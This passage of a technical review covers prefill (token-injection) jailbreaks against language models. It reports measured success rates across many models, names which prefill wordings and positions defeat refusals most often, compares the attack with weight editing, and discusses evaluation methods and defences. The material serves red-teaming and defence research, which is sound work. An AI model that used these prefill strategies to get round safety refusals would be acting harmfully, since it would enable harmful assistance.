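For Model A this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50, and for Model B (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. The formula as written applies to one-shot rates. An any-of-K rate requires the error rates of the full K-attempt procedure.

The correction is unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With a difference of 0.60, an error of 3 points in the measured ASR changes the estimate of a by 5 points. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the same error changes it by 30 points, so the correction can't make up for a judge that does little better than chance.

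Low success rates are hard to estimate accurately even with a good judge. Suppose the measured ASR is 5% and the TPR is 0.90. If the FPR is 0.02, the true rate is about 3.4%, but if it is 0.04, the true rate is about 1.2%. Telling these two FPRs apart would take hundreds of human labels. An estimate below 0 or above 1 means the error rates don't fit the data, either by chance or because they were measured on a different model or attack.

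Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes false successes but doesn't add back real successes the judge missed. In the example above, it gives 0.45 for Model A and 0.38 for Model B, so the two models still look different and both estimates are too low.

Precision also depends on how common successes are. On Gao's data, where about 45% of responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5%, and the published figures imply an FPR of about 16%. If the same error rates held for 1,000 responses with 50 real successes, the classifier would count about 49 of the real successes and about 152 failures as successes, so its precision would be 24%.

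An evaluator who can afford human labels can avoid the division by labelling a random sample of the judge's successes and another of its failures. The true rate is then the ASR times the share of judged successes that are real, plus (1 − ASR) times the share of judged failures that are really successes. For Model A, those shares are 75% and 12.5%, so the true rate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50. Only the second sample can reveal successes that the judge missed, though it is easy to leave out because most of it will be refusals. In Vega and colleagues' study, for example, the hand-labelled rate was much higher than the classifier's.

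## Measured success rates of token injection

The largest study of token injection, which Struppek and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 50 open-weight models from six providers. Every model gave harmful responses under attack. The main dataset, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study tried each request 115 times with prefills, drawn from 23 strategies, and 115 times without. Unless stated otherwise, a response counts as a success only if both of the study's judges accepted it.

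### Results for six large models

Struppek and colleagues concentrated on six recent models. In this table, each prefill rate follows its matching control.

| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | Best strategy | Any of 115, no prefill | All strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100.0% |
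| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

With all 115 prefills available, the attack worked on nearly every request for five of the six models. It succeeded on seven fewer requests for GLM-4.7 than for the two models at 100%. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, but the number of successful requests still rose from 1 to 135 out of 179.

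An attacker who uses one strategy throughout succeeds less often, and success rates vary more between models. The study's main text puts Qwen3-Next Instruct's best-strategy rate above 90%, but its appendix, the source of the table's figures, gives 87.2%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 are for compressed versions, which store the parameters at lower precision to save memory.

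DeepSeek-R1 had the highest best-strategy rate but gained the least from the full set of prefills, about 16 percentage points, as its control rate of 83.2% left little room for an increase. On StrongREJECT, whose 313 requests cover a wider range of harms, its control rate was only 21.7%, and prefills raised it by 68 points to 90.1%. Across the six models, all-strategies rates on StrongREJECT ranged from 79.6% to 96.5%, and best-strategy rates from 41.9% to 85.9%.

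The same contrast appears among the other 44 models. On ClearHarm, the attack success rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 93.3% without prefills to 98.3% with all of them, while the rate for the largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model rose from 0.6% to 96.6%. The Qwen model is far safer than the Llama model without prefills, but almost equally exposed to an attacker who can write prefills and try many of them.

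### Model size and the wording of the prefill

Larger models were not clearly harder to attack. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter chat model refused more reliably without prefills than the 8-billion-parameter one, with any-of-115 control rates of 67.0% and 93.3% respectively. Prefills removed most of that advantage, with all-strategies rates of 97.2% and 98.3%. Rates this close to 100% could hide a difference, but the best-strategy rates were also close, at 91.1% and 93.3%.

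Qwen3-2507 Thinking seemed to be an exception because its all-strategies rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, might explain why this family behaves differently. But the design can't fully account for the lower rates, because the Instruct versions at the same three sizes reached 85.5%, 96.6% and 96.6%. The judging rule seems to matter more, since the Thinking models reached 92.7%, 97.2% and 97.2% when judged by GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, and all exceeded 99% when judged by Qwen3Guard alone.

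The wording of the prefill made a much larger difference than the size of the model. Averaged over the six main models, with five variants per request, a general statement of agreement succeeded for 19.6% of requests. Agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded for 47.1%. Three more elaborate strategies did better still:

- Prefills that imitated an internal system message averaged 73.7%.
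- Prefills with invented scholarly references averaged 67.5%.
- Prefills that presented the answer as the continuation of an instruction averaged 67.3%.

Strategies that scrambled the text, for example by reversing it or breaking it up with punctuation, consistently had low success rates. Some strategies suited particular models, such as switching to another language, which worked well on GPT-OSS and Kimi K2 Thinking.

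A low success rate may reflect a weak prefill. Most of these models resist a general phrase of agreement fairly well but fail on most requests when the prefill is better written, so testers should report which kinds of prefill they used.

### Where the prefill goes in a reasoning model

For GPT-OSS 120B, the position of the prefill affected the result most. When the prefill was at the start of the reasoning stage, the all-strategies rate was 25.1%. When the testers skipped the reasoning and put the prefill at the start of the final answer, two versions of the test gave 100% and 98.3%.

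Most of that increase came from the prefills, but part of it came from skipping the reasoning, which weakened the model's refusals even without a prefill. The any-of-115 control rate was 0.6% with the reasoning, and 29.6% and 18.4% in the two tests without it.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its best-strategy rate was 96.1% when the prefill opened the reasoning and 66.5% when the testers skipped the reasoning. The difference is partly due to scoring, since Struppek and colleagues counted harmful reasoning as a success even if a refusal followed. The newer Qwen3 models mostly reasoned even when the testers tried to skip the reasoning. Tests of a reasoning model therefore need to cover both prefill positions to establish that it is safe at both.

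General-purpose prefills also understated how vulnerable the two most resistant models were. A prefill tailored to GPT-OSS 120B reached a 92.2% success rate without skipping the reasoning stage. Its harmful responses averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose prefills in the final answer, although many of them reached the test's length limit. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, or to 83.8% when it also ended the reasoning early. Struppek and colleagues developed the GPT-OSS prefill on requests outside the test set and without extensive tuning, so a determined attacker might do better.

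Qwen3-Next Thinking's measured resistance also depends heavily on the rule that both judges must accept the same response. This is unusual compared with its Instruct counterpart, which has no separate reasoning stage.

| Judge | Thinking: best strategy | Thinking: all strategies | Instruct: best strategy | Instruct: all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | 87.7% | 95.5% | 88.8% | 97.2% |
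| Qwen3Guard alone | 97.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Both on the same response | 32.4% | 75.4% | 87.2% | 97.2% |

Each judge's own rate requires it to accept only one of five responses, and the two judges can accept different ones. They evidently often did so on the Thinking model. A plausible reason is that they weighed its mix of harmful reasoning and refusals differently. People would have to read the disputed responses to settle whether 32.4% or a figure nearer 90% describes the model better. Until they do, the model's apparent advantage over the other five is uncertain.

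### What the attack costs in capability

An attack that makes a model answer may also make its answers worse. To measure this, Struppek and colleagues gave the models harmless problems with prefills of the same 23 types. They took the problems from MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and averaged accuracy over five attempts per problem.

GPT-OSS 120B solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems without a prefill. Almost every strategy lowered that score by 10 to 54 points when the prefill opened the final answer and the model skipped its reasoning. Imitated system messages, the most successful strategy on average, lowered it by 17.4 points to 78.8%. Invented references lowered it by 37.7 points and continued instructions by 33.9. The average loss on GPQA Diamond was 14.8 points.

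The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most strategies, and a few prefills slightly improved their scores. The larger drops came mainly from prefills that disrupted the text, which rarely worked as attacks. Both models largely kept their performance on GPQA Diamond, though some strategies lowered it.

Struppek and colleagues attribute the losses on GPT-OSS to the missing reasoning stage. The results with the tailored prefill support this, since the model's scores fell by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. But that prefill was also worded differently from the others. Running the same problems with the reasoning skipped and no prefill would separate the two effects.

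The loss may matter little for requests like those in ClearHarm, which mostly ask for information that the model either has or lacks. It would matter more for a harmful project that requires the model to work something out. Struppek and colleagues did not test highly specialised technical requests, so a 100% success rate on GPT-OSS doesn't show that the attacked model could help with them.

### Comparison with weight-edited models

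Anyone who can prefill an open-weight model on their own machine can also change its weights. A common method, called abliteration, edits the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. Struppek and colleagues compared token injection with edited versions of three models. They gave the edited versions each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill.

| Model | Edited weights, 5 attempts | Best strategy, 5 attempts | All strategies, 115 attempts |
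|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100.0% |

Struppek and colleagues describe the edited models' rates as roughly matching the all-strategies rates. The numbers do roughly match, but the prefill attack had 23 times as many attempts. When both had five attempts, the edited models had higher rates in all three cases, by 46 percentage points for Qwen3-Next Thinking and by 4 and 8 points for the others. Even this comparison slightly favours the prefills, because it uses the best of 23 strategies.

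In a second comparison, Struppek and colleagues measured the quality of the harmful responses. For each request, they took the most helpful prefilled response and the most helpful response from the edited model, giving priority to longer ones, and used GPT-5.2 to judge which was clearer, more complete and deeper. They ran each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the response shown first. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled response in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS 120B, but chose the edited model's response in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Tailored prefills raised the prefilled responses' share of wins for Qwen3-Next Thinking to 28.5%.

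In this comparison too, prefilling had more attempts and therefore more responses to choose from. That weakens the result for GPT-OSS, where prefilling won, but makes the results for Qwen3-Next more convincing, because the edited models won with far fewer responses. Editing may also have damaged the models' general abilities, which could help explain why the edited GPT-OSS wrote poorer answers.

Prefilling is not always the best choice for an attacker with a downloaded model. It avoids the work of editing the weights, and on GPT-OSS it worked nearly as well. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, however, edited weights gave more successes from the same number of attempts and usually better answers.

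### Newer open-weight models

Models from newer families are still easy to attack when they have no added defence. *J-Anchor* reports results without defences for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, along with the older Llama 3.1 8B. Each model gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely token, and the HarmBench classifier judged only the text the model wrote. Qwen3.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. The ranges below cover AdvBench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

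| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0–5.0% | 80.5–89.0% | 90.6–94.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0–1.3% | 64.2–79.0% | 83.0–91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9–10.1% | 54.1–65.2% | 88.0–90.4% |

These rates come from single attempts, so repeated attempts can't explain the increase. Without a prefill, the two newer models refused more reliably than Llama 3.1, but the short prefill worked on them more often.

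The 500-token prefills worked even more often, but a prefill that long can contain more than an agreeing phrase. It can include part of the harmful answer, which the model then only has to continue. The rates in the last column therefore apply to attackers who already have a partial answer or can get one from another model.

Llama 3.1 8B also appears in the larger study, with a very different control rate. Both studies used StrongREJECT. In *J-Anchor*, the model gave one unaided response to each request, and 1.9% of these responses were harmful. Struppek and colleagues made 115 unaided attempts at each request and got at least one harmful response to 80.5% of the requests. The sampling settings and judges also differed.

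### Hosted models

Success rates on hosted models range from almost zero to nearly 100%. In a 2025 study of six commercial models, Li and colleagues reported rates of up to 99.82% on AdvBench requests. They also found that adding a prefill made existing jailbreaks substantially more successful. Newer models have since superseded all six models.

TrendAI, a security company, measured much lower rates in *Sockpuppeting* (April 2026), which covers 11 models from four providers. Several of the models were already old by then. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the interfaces of three models blocked the attack.

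The figures for OpenAI's models may not measure token injection. TrendAI lists GPT-4o among the models that accepted a prefill, but *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chat interfaces ignore an assistant turn supplied by the caller and start a fresh response. If that was already true during TrendAI's test, the model wrote its own opening, and the rate doesn't measure its response to a prefill.

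In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues reported results for three hosted models whose interfaces still accepted prefills. DeepSeek V4 Flash came out in April 2026, and the other two in late 2025. Each model gave one response to each of 100 AdvBench requests. The attacks supplied the start of a compliant answer, made-up reasoning in favour of helping, or both.

| What the attacker supplied | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
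|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| General opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Request-specific opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Invented reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented reasoning and general opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Invented reasoning and request-specific opening | 97% | 76% | 0% |

An opening that named the subject of the request was much more effective on DeepSeek V4 Flash than a general one, as it had been in the open-weight study. For 22% of the requests, the general opening led the model to write more than a sentence of harmful text and then stop. Brůna and colleagues counted these partial answers as failures.

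Invented reasoning alone had almost no effect when Brůna and colleagues tested it. They supplied complete reasoning, so the model could still begin its answer with a refusal. Struppek and colleagues measured high success rates on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking with prefills that only opened the reasoning. The model continued from there, and they counted harmful text within the reasoning.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also served as the judge, so it graded its own responses as well as the other models'. A person regraded 100 of DeepSeek's responses, all from the test that combined invented reasoning with a general opening, and gave exactly the same grade in 92 cases. This supports the judge's grades for one entry in the table, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge was on Gemini or Claude.

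Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case so far of a model that accepted prefills but resisted their effect. The attack success rate never exceeded 1%, although up to 8% of its responses were partly harmful. The test used only two kinds of opening and one attempt per request. GPT-OSS 120B also resisted most general-purpose prefills in its reasoning stage, but a tailored one succeeded.

Such resistance may occur because the model detects that it didn't write the opening. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models can distinguish their own earlier text from inserted or edited text at better than chance rates, sometimes by relying on superficial cues such as style and formatting. If a model refuses for this reason, a prefill closer to its own writing style might still succeed.

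Resistance can also weaken from one version to the next. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a public report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly less resistant to prefills. Customers can't prefill either model through Anthropic's own service, so ordinary users can't exploit this decline there.

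## Comparing rates across models, datasets and attack families

The success rates available for comparing the safety of two models, or the strength of two attacks, usually come from separate studies that used different requests, prefills, numbers of attempts and judges. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues published a framework for deciding when such rates can be compared.

### What a rate estimates

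The framework starts from an analogy with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on standard care are alive after three years. These figures describe the people in the trial, but to claim that the treatment is better for future patients, researchers have to use them as estimates of survival in a wider population. The quantity a figure estimates is called its estimand. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the estimands would differ, and a larger trial wouldn't make the figures comparable.

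The estimand of an attack success rate is the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from some population of harmful requests. Three things define it:

- the success criteria, s, which determine whether a response gives harmful help with a request
- the distribution of requests, D, which covers what attackers might ask for and how often
- the attack conditions, C, which cover what the attacker can reach, know and spend

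For a single attempt per request, the estimand is:

α = Pr[ s(response, r) = 1 ], with r drawn from D and the attack run under C

A test can only approximate these. The dataset stands in for D, the judge for s, and the test program for C.

Two rates are comparable if their estimands correspond to the same question, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own estimand. A one-shot rate and an any-of-392 rate fail the first condition even with a perfect judge. The second condition fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, even if the test is otherwise identical.

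A tester could measure a precisely defined rate and still learn nothing about safety, for example if a harmful response were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

Using the same test on two models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trained its newer model on the test's requests, a lower attack success rate may only mean that the model learned to refuse those requests. A valid comparison can also use different materials. For example, a test for toxic speech in English and French needs different text in each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

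These conditions apply only to comparisons. A single harmful response is enough to show that a model can fail.

### What a prefill adds to the attack conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues designed their framework for attacks that change the prompt or the system's settings, and they say attacks that rely on access to the weights or to fine-tuning need a different setup. Token injection doesn't fit neatly into either group because it changes neither the request nor the weights.

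A tester could treat the prefill as one more setting, but two tests with the same temperature and very different prefills might then look alike. It is clearer to give the prefill its own term. If ŷ(r) is the prefill for request r, the estimand becomes:

α = Pr[ s(the model's continuation of ŷ(r), r) = 1 ]

The attack conditions then have to specify three more things.

A description of the attack conditions should state whether the attacker can write the start of the reasoning, the start of the final answer or both, and whether they can revise the prefill after seeing a response.

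**Length.** In Qi and colleagues' tests, longer openings taken from real harmful answers succeeded more often.

Some prefills only agree to help, while others name the subject or supply part of the answer. When a prefill supplies part of the answer, the success criteria should count only what the model adds.

Two distinctions that Chouldechova and colleagues draw for prompts also apply to prefills. An attacker can use one fixed prefill for every request or write a new one for each. A researcher can choose the prefill's wording using either separate requests or the test requests, and using the test requests tends to raise the measured rate.

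### What the datasets contain

The five datasets used most often in studies of token injection differ in size and subject, and in how clearly harmful their requests are.

| Dataset | Requests | Subjects | Clarity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | A broad mix, including hacking, fraud and weapons | Mostly direct requests for harmful help |
| HarmBench | 400 in text | A broad mix; a quarter ask for copyrighted text | Varies, since copying a book and making a weapon are very different harms |
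| JailbreakBench | 100 | Ten categories of misuse | Varies, since one category is professional advice |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Disinformation, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime, sexual content and violence | Malicious requests of widely varying severity |
| ClearHarm | 179 | Mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Unambiguous by design |

Researchers often use only part of a dataset, as Nguyen and colleagues did with AdvBench. Two rates "on AdvBench" may therefore share few requests.

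Success rates measured on smaller datasets are less precise. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 requests, 7 with 179 and 4 with 520. The margins are wider if a dataset contains several rewordings of the same request, because attacks on those rewordings tend to succeed or fail together.

A larger problem is that some requests labeled harmful are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests based on the usage policies of five large AI companies, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Without any attack, the success rate ranged from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.52 for Vicuna. For some categories, including adult content, it was between 0.8 and 0.94.

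When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found that these rates partly reflected harmless questions. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked only whether the model could do something. In Chu and colleagues' published example responses, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

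Harmless requests in a dataset distort both the measured success rate and its comparison with the control. Suppose a model always answers 20 of a dataset's 100 requests because they are harmless. On the other 80, it gives harmful help 10% of the time without a prefill and 60% of the time with one.

| | The 80 harmful requests | All 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 10% | 28% |
| Prefill | 60% | 68% |
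| Increase | 50 points | 40 points |

The harmless requests make the model look less safe and the attack look weaker.

ClearHarm avoids most of this problem but covers a narrow range of subjects, so a success rate on it is weak evidence of how an attack would perform on requests involving fraud or harassment.

### Comparing two models

A comparison between two models should use the same requests, number of attempts, success criteria and attacker access for both. The model can vary, along with the chat layout it requires. Sampling settings can be fixed or varied, depending on the question. Struppek and colleagues mostly used each model's default settings, which suits a comparison of models as people normally run them. Using one temperature for every model would suit a comparison of the models apart from their default settings.

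The prefills are harder to hold fixed, because the same wording may suit one model better than another. When general-purpose prefills were placed at the start of the reasoning, the best strategy succeeded on only 17.3% of ClearHarm requests for GPT-OSS 120B, far below the rate for Kimi K2 Thinking. A tailored prefill raised GPT-OSS's rate to about Kimi's level. The general-purpose results show how the models respond to the same strategies. To find out which model better resists a determined attacker, a tester would have to put equal effort into tailoring prefills to each.

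The choice of judge can also reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues' adaptive jailbreak. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Using the same judge for both models doesn't solve this, so a tester needs to check the judge's errors on each model separately.

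Some differences are small enough to be chance. In Struppek and colleagues' study, at least one of the 115 prefills succeeded on 170 of the 179 ClearHarm requests for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a rate of 95.0%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a rate like this, and it works well near 0% and 100%. For a rate p measured on n requests, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

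[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 170 successes in 179 requests, this gives an interval of about 91% to 97%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had 172 successes, but two more successes are no evidence that it is more vulnerable. Kimi K2 Thinking had 179 successes in 179 requests, and even that gives an interval of about 98% to 100%.

The interval treats the dataset as a random sample from a wider population of requests. It doesn't allow for errors by the judge or for a dataset that represents attackers' requests poorly.

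If one model's rate is higher than another's by more than chance and judge errors can explain, the first model is more vulnerable to this attack on requests of this kind. It could still be safer against other attacks or with no attack.

### Comparing two datasets

A tester can see how the dataset affects a rate by changing only the requests and keeping the model, settings, number of attempts, success criteria and method of writing prefills fixed. The prefills may change if each one refers to its request. Struppek and colleagues tested on both ClearHarm and StrongREJECT, which allows this comparison for their six main models. The table gives the best-strategy rate, with five attempts per request.

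| Model | ClearHarm | StrongREJECT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 96.1% | 66.8% | −29.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.6% | 85.9% | −5.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 90.5% | 72.2% | −18.3 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 87.2% | 82.1% | −5.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 73.7% | 72.5% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 41.9% | +9.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the highest rate on ClearHarm and the second lowest on StrongREJECT. The changes between the two datasets range from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 10, so no single correction could convert a rate on one into a rate on the other. The best of the 23 strategies may also differ between the datasets.

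On ClearHarm, DeepSeek-R1's rate is 22 points higher than GLM-4.7's, but on StrongREJECT it is 6 points lower. It is less certain that GLM-4.7 has the higher rate on StrongREJECT than that DeepSeek-R1 loses its lead there. Treating the two StrongREJECT results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for GLM-4.7's lead of about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero.

The reversal also depends on the judge. The table counts a response only if both judges accepted it. On StrongREJECT, DeepSeek-R1 still leads GLM-4.7 by 85.6% to 81.8% when GPT-OSS-Safeguard is the only judge, but GLM-4.7 leads by 84.0% to 76.4% when Qwen3Guard is the only judge. The change of dataset therefore affected what the judges accepted as well as how often the models helped.

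More specific criteria can reduce this kind of disagreement. *GuidedBench* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives judges separate scoring guidelines for each harmful question, which cut the variance between judges by at least 76%.

The dataset can also change how much prefills appear to add, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. For the Llama 3.1 405B chat model, the full set of prefills added 30 points on ClearHarm and 62 on StrongREJECT. The gain was larger on StrongREJECT mainly because the control rate was much lower there.

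A higher rate on one dataset means that the attack works on a larger share of its requests. The model isn't necessarily worse at protecting against that subject, because the requests may be easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about comparisons between types of harm, which they liken to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both datasets came from real requests to a deployed model, the difference would at least show how often the model gives harmful help with each subject.

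### Comparing token injection with a prompt-based attack

To compare attack families, the tester should change only the attack and keep the model, requests, settings, number of attempts and success criteria the same. The tester should also spend similar effort tuning each attack. Comparing the best of 23 prefill strategies with a single role-play prompt gives token injection an advantage that comes from trying more strategies.

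Testers need to check the judge separately for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation of PAP, a prompt-based jailbreak, in which string matching gave a success rate of 0% on every model, while another judge gave up to 43% on GPT models. If a tester used string matching to compare PAP with a prefill, any difference in success rates could come more from the judge than from the attacks.

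In this invented example, each attack gets one attempt at each of the same 100 requests, so the tester can compare their results request by request.

| | Prompt-based attack succeeds | Prompt-based attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token injection succeeds | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Token injection fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Token injection succeeds on 55% of requests and the prompt-based attack on 40%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the 35 requests on which only one attack worked. If b is the number on which only token injection worked, c the number on which only the prompt-based attack worked, and n the total, then:

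Difference = (b − c) ÷ n = (25 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.15

Standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) ÷ n = √(35 − 2.25) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.057

The approximate 95% interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about 4 to 26 points. Token injection is probably the more successful attack on requests like these, but its true lead could be small.

The two overall rates aren't enough to calculate this interval. All three rows below have rates of 55% and 40%, but the attacks overlap to different degrees.

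| Both succeed | Only token injection | Only prompt-based | Neither | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 8 to 22 points |
| 30 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 4 to 26 points |
| 15 | 40 | 25 | 20 | −0.5 to 30.5 points |

In the last row the interval includes zero, so the same 15-point lead could be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study publishes only totals. The same method works for comparing two models tested on the same requests.

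The overlap is also useful to a defender. In the main example, union coverage is 65% with two attempts per request. Blocking prefills would still leave the 40 requests on which the prompt-based attack works.

Testing a hybrid attack requires four runs: no attack, the prefill alone, the changed prompt alone, and both together. A tester who runs only the hybrid can't tell how much each part contributed.

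### When attackers have unequal access

A higher success rate for token injection doesn't show that it is more dangerous on an interface that rejects prefills. Suppose a company tests its own model with internal tools and finds that token injection succeeds on 80% of requests and a prompt-based attack on 30%. If its public service rejects prefills, customers can use only the prompt-based attack, so the relevant rate for them is 30%. If the company releases the weights, anyone who runs the model can use either attack, and the 80% rate becomes relevant.

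The internal result is still useful because it shows how the model would behave if someone stole the weights or the company began accepting prefills. But the two rates were measured under different attack conditions, so ranking the attacks by danger requires deciding which attackers matter.

Another option is to compare attacks by cost. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. In principle, prefills and prompts could be compared this way, since a prefill on a downloaded model needs hardware but no search for a clever prompt. The leaderboard doesn't provide that comparison because its techniques don't include prefills.

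### Why MLCommons withheld comparative results

MLCommons faced these problems on a larger scale with its jailbreak benchmark. It anonymised the results of version 0.5, a draft release, and warned that its automatic judges' error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. In February 2026, Maple and colleagues published the classification of prompt-based attacks for later versions but no comparative results.

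Their reason was that they hadn't measured the judges' reliability separately for each type of attack. Average accuracy can hide large differences between attacks. Suppose a role-play attack and an encoding attack each succeed on 40% of requests, and a judge never reports a false success but detects 95% of the real successes from role play and only 50% of those from encoding. It would report success rates of 38% and 20%, making role play seem almost twice as effective, even though its average accuracy over the two attacks would be 89%.

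Maple and colleagues concluded that publishing rankings in these circumstances could mislead readers. They want other organisations to be able to reproduce later results, which should have an explicit method for choosing attacks, code that others can audit, broad coverage of attack types and a check of the judges on each type.

This caution makes sense for a benchmark that companies and auditors may use to approve a model, because a few points could affect the decision. It matters less for large effects. Struppek and colleagues published their comparisons in the same month without a table of judge errors for each model. Some of their increases, such as a rise of 96 points on one Qwen model, are too large for ordinary judge errors to explain, but differences of a few points between models in the same study are much less reliable.

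### What a report should state

A report of a success rate for token injection should give:

- the exact model version, interface and sampling settings, and evidence that the prefill reached the model as the start of its response
- the dataset and its version, the number of requests used, and how the researchers chose them
- who wrote the prefills, and their position, length and type of content, without publishing working attack text
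- whether the researchers chose the wording on the test requests or on separate ones
- the number of attempts per request and the rule for combining them, for both the attack and the control
- the success criteria, the judge, the text it read, and its error rates on each model and attack
- the rates with and without the attack, with intervals
- the result for each request, so that others can make paired comparisons
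- the kind of attacker and the kind of requests to which the conclusion applies

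## Testing whether a defence holds against injected tokens

A defence that stops prompt-based jailbreaks may do nothing against a prefill. If it works only by making the model less likely to begin its reply by agreeing, an attacker gets round it by writing that beginning for the model.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that a defence can stop most prompt-based jailbreaks and still usually fail against injected tokens. Their training method cut the average success rate of six prompt-based jailbreaks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 10.9% to 0.5%. Prefilling the defended model's responses succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, depending on the length of the prefill.

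A defence can also hold against injected tokens but fail against prompt-based jailbreaks. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model further trained to break off harmful responses. This model refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill. But AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by genetic search, succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 92% against the undefended model. A defence therefore needs a separate test against each family of attack.

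### How the main defences work

Some defences change the model's parameters. Qi and colleagues used recovery training, which fine-tunes a model on responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Coalson and Hong instead try to give the model several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they find a pattern in the hidden states that the model relies on to refuse. They then block that pattern and all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them.

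Answer-Then-Check also works through training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned models on about 80,000 examples with three parts: a short summary of the answer the model would give, a check of that summary against safety policies, and a final answer or refusal. The user sees only the last part. The summary comes before the check because a disguised request can look harmless while the answer to it is plainly harmful.

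Other defences leave the model's parameters unchanged and add software around it. The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* checks the response at regular intervals as the model writes it. At each check, the software makes a temporary copy of the response and inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the software ends the response if they contain a refusal. In the other, a probe reads the hidden state at an inserted token and classifies the response as harmful or harmless. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is.

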